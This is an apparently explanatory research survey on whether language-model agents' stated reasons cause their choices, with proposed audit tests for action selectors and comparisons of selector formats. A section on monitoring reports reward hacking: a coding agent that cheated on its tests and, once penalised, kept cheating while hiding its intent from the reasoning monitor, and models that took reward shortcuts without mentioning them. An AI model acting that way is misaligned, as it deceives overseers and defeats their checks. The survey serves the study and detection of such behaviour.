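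## Testing whether the stated reason caused the choice

A stated reason can be true and sensible and still be a rationalisation. To find out whether it caused the choice, a builder has to change something and see whether the choice changes. Psychologists faced the same problem with people decades before language models, and some tests of models copy their methods.

### What people say about their own choices

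*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which psychologists changed people's behaviour and also asked them about it. In one, people who feared snakes watched slides while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were noise, but when asked directly, they didn't report being less afraid.

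Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by recalling what did. Such explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise. In their best-known experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings, much as a selector might choose among four identical candidates. Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. Philosophers still dispute what this implies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

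The stocking experiment showed that a group's reasons left out a cause, but not which individuals gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify those individuals. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

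People noticed at the time that the photographs had been switched in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). In the other trials, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others described the face the person had really chosen, so the original choice still influenced them. For example, one person cited a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

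Wu repeated the experiment with a task closer to a selector's. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot responses, and a later page sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They did not notice 91% of the 200 switches. One participant praised the switched response as "specific and accurate", although it incorrectly called Lucifer a planet.

These experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, but the reasons they give for their real choices may still be true. Likewise, if a model can justify an action it didn't choose, its stated reasons for the actions it does choose may still be true.

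### Changing something the reason leaves out

The rotation test described earlier can also show whether the stated reasons are faithful, if the builder reads them. Suppose a selector's reasons always mention merit and never position. If rotating the actions changes the pick more often than repeating the same prompt does, position influenced the choice and the reasons omitted it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was "A". The models chose "A" more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

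In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

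A planted hint is somewhat artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looked for the same problem without one. The researchers asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate ranged from 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

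A builder can do the same with two candidates by showing them to the selector in both orders and comparing its reasons. If the selector picks A because "it investigates before acting" and then, with the order reversed, picks B because "it acts without further delay", it has applied opposite standards to the same two commands, so at least one of these reasons doesn't fully explain its pick.

### Changing the fact the reason relies on

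A test can also change something the reason does mention. In the OCaml example, the selector's stated reason for picking command D was that an existing compiler file had failed to run and D would investigate why. Suppose the candidate set also contains a command E, which runs the compiled test program. In the real history E is useless, because the compilation failed and there is no program to run. The builder edits the history so that the compilation succeeded, then has the selector choose again from the same candidates. The edit removes the reason for D and makes E the sensible next step. A selector that chose D to investigate the failure should now choose E. If it still chooses D, the failure probably did not cause the original choice.

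The edit has to change which candidate is best. If D would still be the best choice for another reason, the selector's staying with D doesn't show whether the stated reason caused the choice. The builder also needs a control that changes an irrelevant detail, such as a timestamp, because a selector that changes its pick after every edit isn't responding to the fact.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, built a large benchmark on this principle. "Causal state binding" is Jia's term for an agent's actions following the information that should decide them, and ignoring the rest. The model reads a situation and returns one of six actions, such as choosing option A, deferring, or vetoing the action. Before the model answers, the program decides which action should follow from the edited information, and doesn't include that label in the prompt. Each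 kind of information gets the score

$B = P(\text{expected action} \mid \text{decisive fact changed}) - P(\text{action changed} \mid \text{irrelevant detail changed})$

A selector that makes the expected move 90% of the time but also changes its action after 15% of irrelevant edits would score 0.75.

When Jia removed only the decisive information from the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. Random guessing among six actions would be correct about 17% of the time, so the model probably chose a default action that was usually wrong. With four small open models, giving the model the decisive information from a different situation lowered accuracy in all 240 combinations of model, prompt format and task type.

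These results show that the models used the information, but the tasks made it easy to use. In one experiment, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max chose correctly every time when they saw only the decisive field, but that field contained the code of the action to take. Copying a code from the prompt is far simpler than working out from a terminal log which command to run. Jia also warns that "causal" here refers to the experimenter's edits and does not mean that a written trace reveals the mechanism inside the model.

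In a more practical test, six models had to find the file that needed fixing for real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Jia tried to predict which attempts would succeed from eight ordinary features, including the model's identity, its confidence and the length of its rationale. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one, was 0.873. Adding a score for how well the model's choices followed the decisive information raised it to 0.935. The result applies to finding the file, not repairing it, but it suggests that this score can identify unreliable choices that confidence and rationale length don't reveal.

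### Cutting or replacing the reasoning before the pick

When a selector writes an analysis before it chooses, the builder can alter the analysis and see whether the choice changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with filler, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing or wrong, the model probably didn't need that part. How much models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and larger models often relied on it less.

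In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed version of this test on an acting agent. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned and chose left, right, up or down. For each of 1,276 decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 different points, each time adding a phrase that forced an immediate answer and recording the probability of each move.

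The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 34% with no reasoning, not far above the 25% expected from four equally likely moves. That average rose to 92% in the last quarter of the reasoning. In between, the most probable move changed six times on average. The reasoning was therefore usually more than a justification for a choice the model had already made.

The model's leading move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, which then continued for a median of another 524 tokens. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify the sentence stating the model's conclusion, the preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens, so treating it as the moment of decision dates the decision too late.

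To test whether the reasoning text itself influenced the move, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. The model assigned 60% to 67% probability to the move that had followed the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on the given grid.

They also added a single sentence claiming that the second most likely move was correct. How often the model switched to it depended on how strongly it already favoured the move it would eventually make:

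| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. A sentence that names an answer may work partly as an instruction, so the experiment with borrowed reasoning is better evidence that the model uses ordinary reasoning text. That experiment still doesn't show that every reason in the text mattered, because the researchers replaced whole passages at once.

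For a selector, the simplest version of this test is to force it to choose a letter at several points in its analysis, including before the first word. If the selector already picks D 95% of the time before writing anything, the analysis can't have contributed much. If D starts at 30% and rises to 95% after the sentence about the failed compilation, that sentence may well be the cause, and the builder can delete it to check whether the selector still picks D as often.

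### When an agent's stated beliefs and its actions disagree

Okcu and colleagues also asked whether the agent's actions fitted what it appeared to know. They analysed 200 runs with 3,194 steps in total. To estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door, they trained probes, small programs that predict such facts from the model's internal activity. They then inferred from the agent's own choices how much it valued each state. If $q$ is the estimated belief about the current state and $g(s,a)$ is the inferred value of the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, the belief-action gap is

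$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s,a)]$

For example, if moving up has an expected value of 0.8 under the agent's beliefs and moving right has an expected value of 0.5, an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.3. An agent with mistaken beliefs can have a gap of zero, because the measure depends only on whether the action fits those beliefs.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The agent's actions therefore became more consistent with its estimated beliefs, even though the probes identified its exact position less often after reasoning (13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%). Both gaps depend on a rough estimate of what the agent valued, which correctly predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions,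 so the gaps are not strictly comparable.

At three steps, the agent moved into a wall although the same model, shown the same grid, correctly reported that the direction was blocked. These cases are weak evidence that the agent acted against what it knew. The researchers picked these steps because the agent had failed, and they asked about the wall in a separate run. The question may have directed the model to a detail that played no part in the original decision.

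A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. As the model reasoned, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked it six questions about its surroundings and whether it had the key. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers were still correct. A selector can likewise give a grounded reason, one that describes the state accurately, and still choose on some other basis.

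### Telling the selector that it picked another candidate

The card trick sometimes works on models too. After the selector chooses B, the program tells it that it chose A and asks why A is better. Wu did this with fifteen models, using 200 pairs of chatbot responses. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first picked B because it steered the conversation towards a solution. When told that it had preferred A, it argued that A was focused and B was a confusing tangent.

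The nine models detected the switch much more often than the people in Wu's experiment, but they had an advantage because their original choice and reasoning were still in the prompt. To see how much this helped, Wu removed the reasoning and left only the letter. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four models, most in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every false claim, and one improved. So some models seem to detect the switch by comparing it with their written reasoning, while others probably reread the candidates or the letter.

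Wu also told models correctly what they had chosen but pressed them to change their minds, and the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A builder who asks "are you sure?" may therefore get a new pick and a new reason without supplying any new information.

Models tend to stick with an answer they have already given, but *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that this bias almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model. A builder who wants a selector to review its own pick can therefore present the pick as another model's.

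Experiments on hidden choices help explain these results. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and later asked which they had chosen. The answers were spread across all ten. The conversation contained no record of a choice, so every run was in the same state and the models had nothing to retrieve. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the context beforehand, the models recovered it in all 160 cases.

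Similarly, the explanation a model gave after choosing matched whichever option it had picked. When the researchers had put both a choice and a reason into the context, the model gave that reason. Models can thus report an earlier reason if one is available to them, but otherwise they make one up to suit the choice. A builder therefore shouldn't ask for a rationale in a new call that contains only the candidates and the pick, because the answer, however honest it sounds, can only be a new argument for the pick.

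If a selector defends a candidate it didn't choose, the explanations it gives after choosing are weak evidence of why it chooses anything. Its explanation of the real choice may still be correct, because it could have a reason for preferring one candidate even if it can defend others.

### Reasons rewritten to fit the action

Sometimes the harness creates the mismatch between reason and action. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, simulated groups of agents that decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each agent, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, wrote an answer followed by a one-sentence reason. The program drew the action at random from the model's temperature-adjusted probabilities for each action, rather than simply using the written answer.

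An agent that was 60% in favour of escalating an alert could therefore write an argument for escalation, only for the program to draw dismissal. When agents could read one another's reasons, the written reason contradicted the action drawn in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The program discarded these reasons. It had the model write a new one for the action drawn in 11.0% of decisions and left the reason blank in the other 16.2%.

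Magistrali and Shani attribute these rates to their sampling method, so the rates don't measure how often models contradict themselves. The new reasons are rationalisations, because the model wrote them to explain an action that a random draw had already chosen. The original reasons may also be rationalisations, because the agents wrote them after their answers.

Reasons that did not cause the choice can also enter an agent's log in less obvious ways. A harness may break a tie at random, replace a malformed command with the next candidate, or average the votes from several rotations. If it then prompts a model to explain the result, the explanation will leave out the step that determined the action. The log should record the rule or random draw used in that step, and keep the original text even when it supports a different candidate.

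### Comparing reported preferences with trained ones

Nobody can observe the true cause of a model's choice, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained known causes into models in *Self-Interpretability*.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision, such as choosing between apartments. Each character has a secret weight from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes. If option $o$ has the value $o_i$ on attribute $i$ and the character's weights are $\omega_i$, the character chooses the option with the highest total

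$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$

Suppose a character weighs only two attributes, quiet at 80 and size at −20. An apartment that scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.2 for size has a weighted total of 68, and one that scores 0.4 for quiet and 0.9 for size has a total of 14, so the character chooses the smaller, quieter one.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then had each model make new choices and calculated the weights it was using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute.

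The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the models' reports barely correlated with these weights (0.10 and −0.01). The weights were random, so the trained models couldn't have guessed them from what people normally want in an apartment. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which weren't in the conversation.

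Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also became more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation they cite for people is about 0.80.

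This is the best evidence here that models can describe what drives their choices. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the models reported general preferences, not their reasons for a particular choice. The researchers also can't tell whether the models examined anything internally, since training them to choose in a certain way may have taught them to describe themselves that way too.

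A builder can measure how much different attributes of a candidate action affect a selector's choices without training the selector. People or a program first rate each candidate on a few attributes, such as how much it would reveal, how reversible it is and how long it is. A regression on a few hundred choices then estimates the weight of each attribute, and the builder compares these weights with the selector's stated priorities. If reversibility is the stated top priority but its estimated weight is near zero, the selector's account of itself is unreliable, however good each individual reason sounds. Attributes that tend to occur together need separate tests, since the regression can't separate their effects.

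### Incomplete reasons and reasoning the model needs

A reason that leaves out a cause may be incomplete without being false. The prompt from Kang and colleagues limits the selector to 30 words, which is too few to list every influence. Plunkett and colleagues point out that most tests of written reasoning check whether a model mentions the factors that influenced it without being asked, not whether it could name them if asked.

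Asking directly about the omitted cause addresses this objection only in part. If a selector denies that position mattered and the rotation test shows that it did, the answer is false, not just incomplete. But if it admits that position "may have played a role", it may just be repeating common knowledge about language models. Like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, it can be right by accident if it relies on a plausible theory. A builder can check for this by asking the same question about picks that rotation didn't change. If the selector admits to position bias just as often there, its admissions don't help identify which picks position affected.

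Another objection is that some reasoning is hard to fake because the model needs it to make the choice. A selector comparing two deployment scripts may have to work out which ports are free and in what order the services start before it can tell which script will run. If it can't do this in one step, it has to write down intermediate results, and its choice then depends on them. The grid experiment partly supports this, since the move the model chose after reasoning was barely more likely than the others when it didn't reason. By contrast, a model can follow a hint or favour the first slot without mentioning it.

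This distinction matters for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads an agent's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Monitorability is how reliably such a reader can detect bad behaviour from the reasoning. Incomplete reasoning can still be enough, as long as it reveals the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

In developers' own experiments, models' written reasoning sometimes revealed why they acted as they did and sometimes left it out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a coding agent that learned to cheat on its tests. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on tasks with a simple shortcut to the reward. The models took the shortcut almost always, but in most of the tasks they mentioned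 it less than 2% of the time. The results probably differ because cheating on a coding task takes several steps of planning, while the shortcut took none.

Training can also destroy this source of evidence. When Baker and colleagues penalised the coding agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. Training a selector to give reasons that reviewers approve of carries the same risk. Its reasons may become more convincing because it chooses better, or only because it has learned what to write. If its results on the tests above stay the same, it has more likely just learned what to write.

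### An audit of 100 picks

Suppose a builder has the records of 100 picks, and every stated reason cites a specific fact from the history. None mentions position. All the numbers below are invented. The builder sends the selector three altered versions of each prompt:

1. **Control.** The candidates keep their order, and an irrelevant detail, such as a timestamp, changes. The pick changes in 6 cases.
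2. **New slot.** The chosen candidate moves to another position. The pick changes in 26 cases.
3. **New fact.** The history changes so that the stated reason no longer holds and another candidate becomes the better choice. The pick changes in 70 cases.

This takes 300 selector calls, and the harness doesn't have to execute any commands. Most of the work is editing the histories, because each must stay consistent after the change.

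Some picks would have changed anyway, as the control shows. If a share $b$ of picks changes in the control and a share $f$ in a test, and every pick that depends on the tested feature changes when it does, the share that depends on it is

$d = \frac{f - b}{1 - b}$

This gives 21% for the slot and 68% for the stated fact. With only 100 picks, the figure for the slot has a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 32%, so position clearly influences this selector but the builder can't say precisely how often. Putting the two tests together gives:

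| | Pick changes with the slot | Pick stays when the slot changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick changes with the fact | 14 | 56 |
| Pick stays when the fact changes | 12 | 18 |

In 56 cases, the selector's choice depended on the fact it cited and not on the action's position, as we would expect if the stated reason were faithful. In 14 cases, both seem to have mattered, so the stated reason is probably true but incomplete. In 12 cases, the choice depended only on position, and the reasons given in these cases are the most likely to be rationalisations.

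In the remaining 18 cases, the selector may have had a second good reason for picking the same candidate, so removing one changed nothing, or something the builder didn't test may have decided the pick. The builder could look for a feature the chosen candidates share, such as having the longest command, and test that next.

About six picks in each test would have changed by chance alone, and the table doesn't show which ones. Before calling a reason a rationalisation, the builder should run each version of that prompt several times. If the selector picks D in 9 out of 10 runs when D is in slot 1 but in 2 out of 10 when D is in slot 3, and editing the fact makes no difference, then its stated reason, the failed compilation, did not decide the pick.

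## Whether a written analysis improves the choice

The tests in the previous section show whether a stated reason caused a pick. A builder who pays for every token also wants to know whether having the selector write an analysis improves its picks. Writing gives a model more computation before it answers, so an analysis may improve the pick even if it never states the real cause.

A faithful analysis can also lead to a bad pick. In the alias task described earlier, the selector chose rewriting the program over investigating a contradiction in the task. Its stated reason was that a rewrite changes something, while an investigation only observes. In one comparison it called the new rule "a heuristic guess that may be incorrect" but still scored the rewrite 6 and the investigation 2. The stated reason may have been the real cause of the choice, and therefore faithful, but the rewrite failed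 the final test.

### Selectors that answer with one letter

Kang and colleagues tested the value of the analysis by removing it. Their usual pairwise selector writes a short comparison, two scores and a verdict. The stripped-down version writes only the letter A or B, and the program reads the probability of each letter. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the model gave to the two letters, candidate A's share is

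$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$

A candidate's final score is its average share over all its comparisons. In a single comparison, probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B give A a share of 0.75. For the trained version, the researchers collected a separate set of about 114,000 judgements from GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only the winning letter from each.

The table compares the two formats on TerminalBench-Lite, with 294 runs per success rate. The selector is always the same size as the generator, and the cost covers the whole agent:

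| Selector | K | Analysis first | Letter only | Difference in successful runs | Change in token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B, untrained | 8 | 41.50% | 38.10% | −10 | −39.2% |
| TMAX-4B, trained | 8 | 43.88% | 41.50% | −7 | −46.8% |
| TMAX-9B, untrained | 4 | 54.42% | 52.72% | −5 | −29.5% |
| TMAX-9B, trained | 4 | 55.44% | 54.42% | −3 | −20.8% |
| TMAX-9B, untrained | 8 | 54.76% | 56.12% | +4 | −20.9% |
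| TMAX-9B, trained | 8 | 57.14% | 59.18% | +6 | −24.1% |
| TMAX-27B, untrained | 8 | 73.13% | 71.77% | −4 | −37.0% |
| TMAX-27B, trained | 8 | 76.19% | 74.15% | −6 | −34.3% |

With eight candidates, the 9B selectors did better without an analysis, while the 4B and 27B selectors did worse. The 9B result reverses with four candidates, and none of the differences is larger than ten runs, so these results don't show that analysis harms models of a certain size. For comparison, Kang and colleagues report 95% intervals of about five or six points either way, or roughly 16 runs, for gains over the plain agent.

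Writing an analysis gave better results in six of the eight comparisons, and the average difference was about one percentage point. That gain is small given the extra tokens, and chance could explain it. The clearest evidence against answering with a letter alone comes from the untrained 4B selector, which scored 38.10% that way, no better than the 38.78% that the plain agent achieved without any selection.

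The two selectors also differ in other ways besides whether they write an analysis. The letter-only selector gives graded probabilities, while the other writes scores, which the program weights by their margins. Their trained versions learned from different examples. A cleaner test would have the selector write its analysis before its letter probabilities are measured.

The experiment also did not test longer reasoning. The analyses were limited to about 160 words, and the selector's reasoning mode was off. When Kang and colleagues turned that mode on for the untrained 9B selector, success rose, but the selector produced nearly five times as much output.

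The letter-only format reduced the 9B agents' total output by 62.8% without training and 44.7% with it, but the cost fell by much less because the selector still has to read the history for every comparison. The savings may be worthwhile when the agent makes several runs. When the trained 9B selector chose at each step and the agent then restarted from a summary, the score was 65.98% at about $0.31 per task with letters only, compared with 60.20% at $0.40 with written analyses. When the selector chose among three whole runs, the score was slightly lower with letters only, at 65.31% compared with 66.33%, but the cost fell from $0.80 to $0.61.

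### What training adds

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untrained selector did not improve the performance of simulated household robots. In its method, VeGAS, a robot sees an image of the room, drafts 16 possible actions such as "pick up the apple", and executes the one that a selector rates highest. The selector judges each action separately. It writes five analyses of the action, each ending in "yes" or "no", and the share of "yes" verdicts is the action's score.

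LangR has 800 test instructions and EB-ALFRED has 300. In the table, the selector starts from the same model as the generator:

| Benchmark | Model | No selector | Untrained selector | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangR | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| EB-ALFRED | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| EB-ALFRED | Gemma-3-4B | 48% | 48% | 51% |

The untrained selector could not reliably identify a correct action, even though most candidate sets contained one. Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge the candidates on LangR, and it found at least one correct action in 68% of sets of two and 89% of sets of ten.

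Recordings of successful robots contain no mistakes to learn from, so the researchers created some:

1. They took about 4,500 successful runs from LangR and 6,500 from ALFRED, the dataset behind EB-ALFRED.
2. They had o3 write a failed version of each run with a realistic mistake, such as fetching the wrong object, putting it in the wrong place or skipping a necessary step.
3. They had o3 write an analysis and a verdict for every action in both versions.
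4. They trained the selector on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

In one example, the correct action is to find a tennis racket. In the failed version, the robot tries to pick up the racket before finding it, and the reason given in the accompanying analysis is that the robot can't grasp an object it hasn't located.

The trained selector helped most on long tasks. Success rose from 25% to 34% on LangR tasks with more objects than the robot had handled in training, and from 22% to 34% on the long tasks in EB-ALFRED. Success fell from 48% to 41% on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance, though each EB-ALFRED category has only 50 tasks. The 3B selector also improved much larger generators, raising Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 30% to 38%. Unlike the selector, the 72B model had no special training on these household tasks, so some of that gain probably comes from what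 the selector learned about the robot's abilities.

All the trained selectors in the table wrote analyses, so we can't use these results to separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of training. In the terminal experiment with eight candidates, training raised success by 2.4 to 3.1 points when the selector wrote an analysis and by 2.4 to 3.4 points when it gave only a letter. This suggests that the benefit of training doesn't depend on writing an analysis.

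### Separate requirements, self-reported confidence and overall scores

The content of an analysis may matter more than its presence. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways for a model to choose among four finished answers to a search question:

- **Own confidence.** The model reports how confident it is in each answer, and the program picks the answer with the highest figure.
- **One overall score.** The model looks for evidence and estimates what share of the question's requirements each answer meets.
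- **Separate requirements.** In FineVerify, the method described earlier, the model labels each requirement supported, not found or contradicted. The program calculates the share that is supported.

The table gives selection accuracy, which counts only questions with a correct answer among the four. Each cell shows GPT-5-mini first, then Gemini-3-flash. The last row estimates recovery from the score of a single attempt, as in the earlier section on measurement:

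| Benchmark | Own confidence | One overall score | Separate requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 97.6% / 90.7% | 95.1% / 90.0% | 99.2% / 95.0% |
| DeepSearchQA | 87.9% / 93.7% | 86.1% / 93.7% | 89.0% / 94.2% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 78.8% / 86.6% | 74.2% / 86.6% | 80.3% / 89.6% |
| GAIA-Search | 82.8% / 98.4% | 87.9% / 96.8% | 89.7% / 96.8% |
| All questions | 88.5% / 92.4% | 87.1% / 92.0% | 90.7% / 94.1% |
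| Estimated recovery | 44% / 41% | 36% / 37% | 54% / 54% |

Checking requirements separately did best with both models, but the margin was small. With GPT-5-mini, it picked the correct answer on nine more of the 419 questions than self-reported confidence did. Its advantage grew with the number of candidate answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy over all questions rose from 60.5% with four candidates to 70.0% with 16, while the two single-score methods levelled off.

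The overall score did no better than self-reported confidence, which is surprising because the model had looked up evidence before scoring. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single score requires the model to make many judgements at once, so its scores for different answers are hard to compare. In a further test, they gave the model the finished list of labels and asked it for the score. Accuracy was the same as with the fixed rule or up to two points lower, so the model's overall impression added nothing once the checks were done.

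How the program treated missing evidence mattered more. When it counted "not found" as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% of a single attempt. Giving half credit for "not found" made almost no difference. A selector that accepts every claim it can't disprove may therefore lose nearly all the benefit of checking.

### Showing or hiding the generator's reasoning

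The selector could also read the reasoning that the generator wrote before each candidate, but both terminal studies hide it. Bhandari and colleagues tell the selector in its prompt that the reasoning is "deliberately withheld" so that it will judge the action itself. Kang and colleagues also instruct their pairwise selector to judge "actual commands, not confident analysis text".

Hiding the generator's reasoning from the selector keeps the selector's judgement more independent. If the generator has misread an error message, its reasoning for several candidates may repeat the mistake, and a selector that reads the mistake repeatedly may accept it. Hiding the reasoning also saves money. With eight candidates, K2-Horizon wrote almost 10,000 tokens per turn, most of which the selector would have to read if the program included the reasoning.

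Some of the benefit of careful reasoning reaches the selector through the command. Bhandari and colleagues found that the selectors tended to pick candidates for which K2-Horizon had produced longer reasoning, even though they could not see it. The study found no clear difference with Qwen3.6-35B.

However, a selector that doesn't see the generator's reasoning loses information, since the reasoning may contain a calculation, an observation from the history or the purpose of a puzzling command. The results for the household robots, whose selector does see the reasoning, suggest how much this can matter. When Singhi and colleagues trained a selector without the camera image, success stayed at 71% on LangR and fell only from 49% to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. They suggest that the reasoning described the room well enough to replace the image. But a selector that relies on this description can't notice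 when the generator has misread the image.

Hiding the reasoning probably lowers a terminal agent's success rate less, because the selector can read the terminal output. Neither terminal study reports success rates with the reasoning shown, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The argument for hiding the generator's reasoning from the selector is that models easily follow confident text. In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, Okcu and colleagues, and Wu described earlier, models changed their choices in response to assertive tool descriptions, borrowed reasoning and pressure to reconsider. This evidence is indirect because none of the experiments gave a selector another model's argument for a command. The borrowed reasoning, for instance, appeared as the agent's own. A trained selector can also resist a bad argument. In one LangR task, the robot had to fetch a sports object, and the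 generator reasoned that it should check the sink for one and therefore pick up a sponge. The selector rejected the action because a sponge isn't a sports object.

A builder can measure how written reasoning affects selection by using saved candidate sets with labelled actions. The selector chooses once from the commands alone, once with the generator's reasoning, and once with arguments that another model has written for every candidate, equally confident whether the candidate is good or bad. If the generator's reasoning raises selection accuracy, it contains useful information. If accuracy falls sharply with the other model's arguments, the selector is responding to persuasion. The builder should then pass on only the facts that the reasoning cites, so that the selector can check them against the history.

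### Checking claims about a command

Scoring a reason by how convincing it sounds rewards fluent writing. It is better to have the selector make claims in its analysis about the current state and the command's effect, which a program can then test. Kang and colleagues already ask for such claims in their pairwise prompt, but their procedure does not check them.

The server task described earlier shows what a check could add. The trained selector chose a Python program passed directly on the command line. Before starting the server, the program would kill every process matching "9090" or "main.go", possibly including itself. The selector identified the matching as broad but did not identify the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol did, and gave the command 2 points and the alternative 9.

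Suppose the selector has to state what must be true for this command to be useful, and the program checks each claim:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program's regression test already passes | Read the latest test output in the history | Supported |
| An old server is running and has to be stopped | Look for one in the history, or run `ss -ltn`, which lists open ports and changes nothing | Not found in the history |
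| The command won't kill itself | Search the command's own text for the strings it uses to choose its targets | Contradicted |

The last check takes one line if the harness has saved the candidate in a file:

```
for s in 9090 main.go; do grep -qF -- "$s" candidate.txt && echo "matches itself: $s"; done
```

The check prints both strings without running any part of the candidate. When a Python program is passed on the command line, Linux includes its full text in the process's command line, so the program is one of its own targets. A trial run with the killing step removed could mislead if the builder saved it as a script first, because the command line would then contain only the script's name, and the program would no longer match itself.

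A model may not think of the one claim that matters. FineVerify reduces the risk of uneven checks by listing the requirements before judging any answer and using the same list for all of them. For terminal commands, a builder could put the same questions to every candidate:

- Do the files and programs that the command needs exist?
- Has the same command already failed, with nothing relevant changed since?
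- Could the command stop or delete something it needs?
- Does it violate an explicit instruction in the task?

The program should give no credit for a claim it can't confirm, but one false claim shouldn't always rule out a candidate. In the test-configuration case described earlier, the selector wrongly called a rival candidate's setting invalid. The setting exists, but it filters files and the rival had given it an error code, so the selector was still right that the rival's repair would not work. The program should check the claims that would change the pick if they were false.

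A program can't confirm a command's effect before running it, but once the harness has run the selected command, it can compare the selector's prediction with the actual output. A log of these comparisons shows how often the selector mispredicts the effects of the commands it picks. When the prediction is specific, such as "all 16 tests will pass", the comparison doesn't require human labels.

The direct evidence for such checks comes from search answers, where looking something up has no side effects and the question contains the requirements. For terminal commands, judging by several criteria barely helped the selector that Kang and colleagues tested, but that selector scored the criteria from the text without looking anything up. Text searches and read-only commands use few resources compared with another model call, so a builder can add them first and test whether they help on whole tasks.
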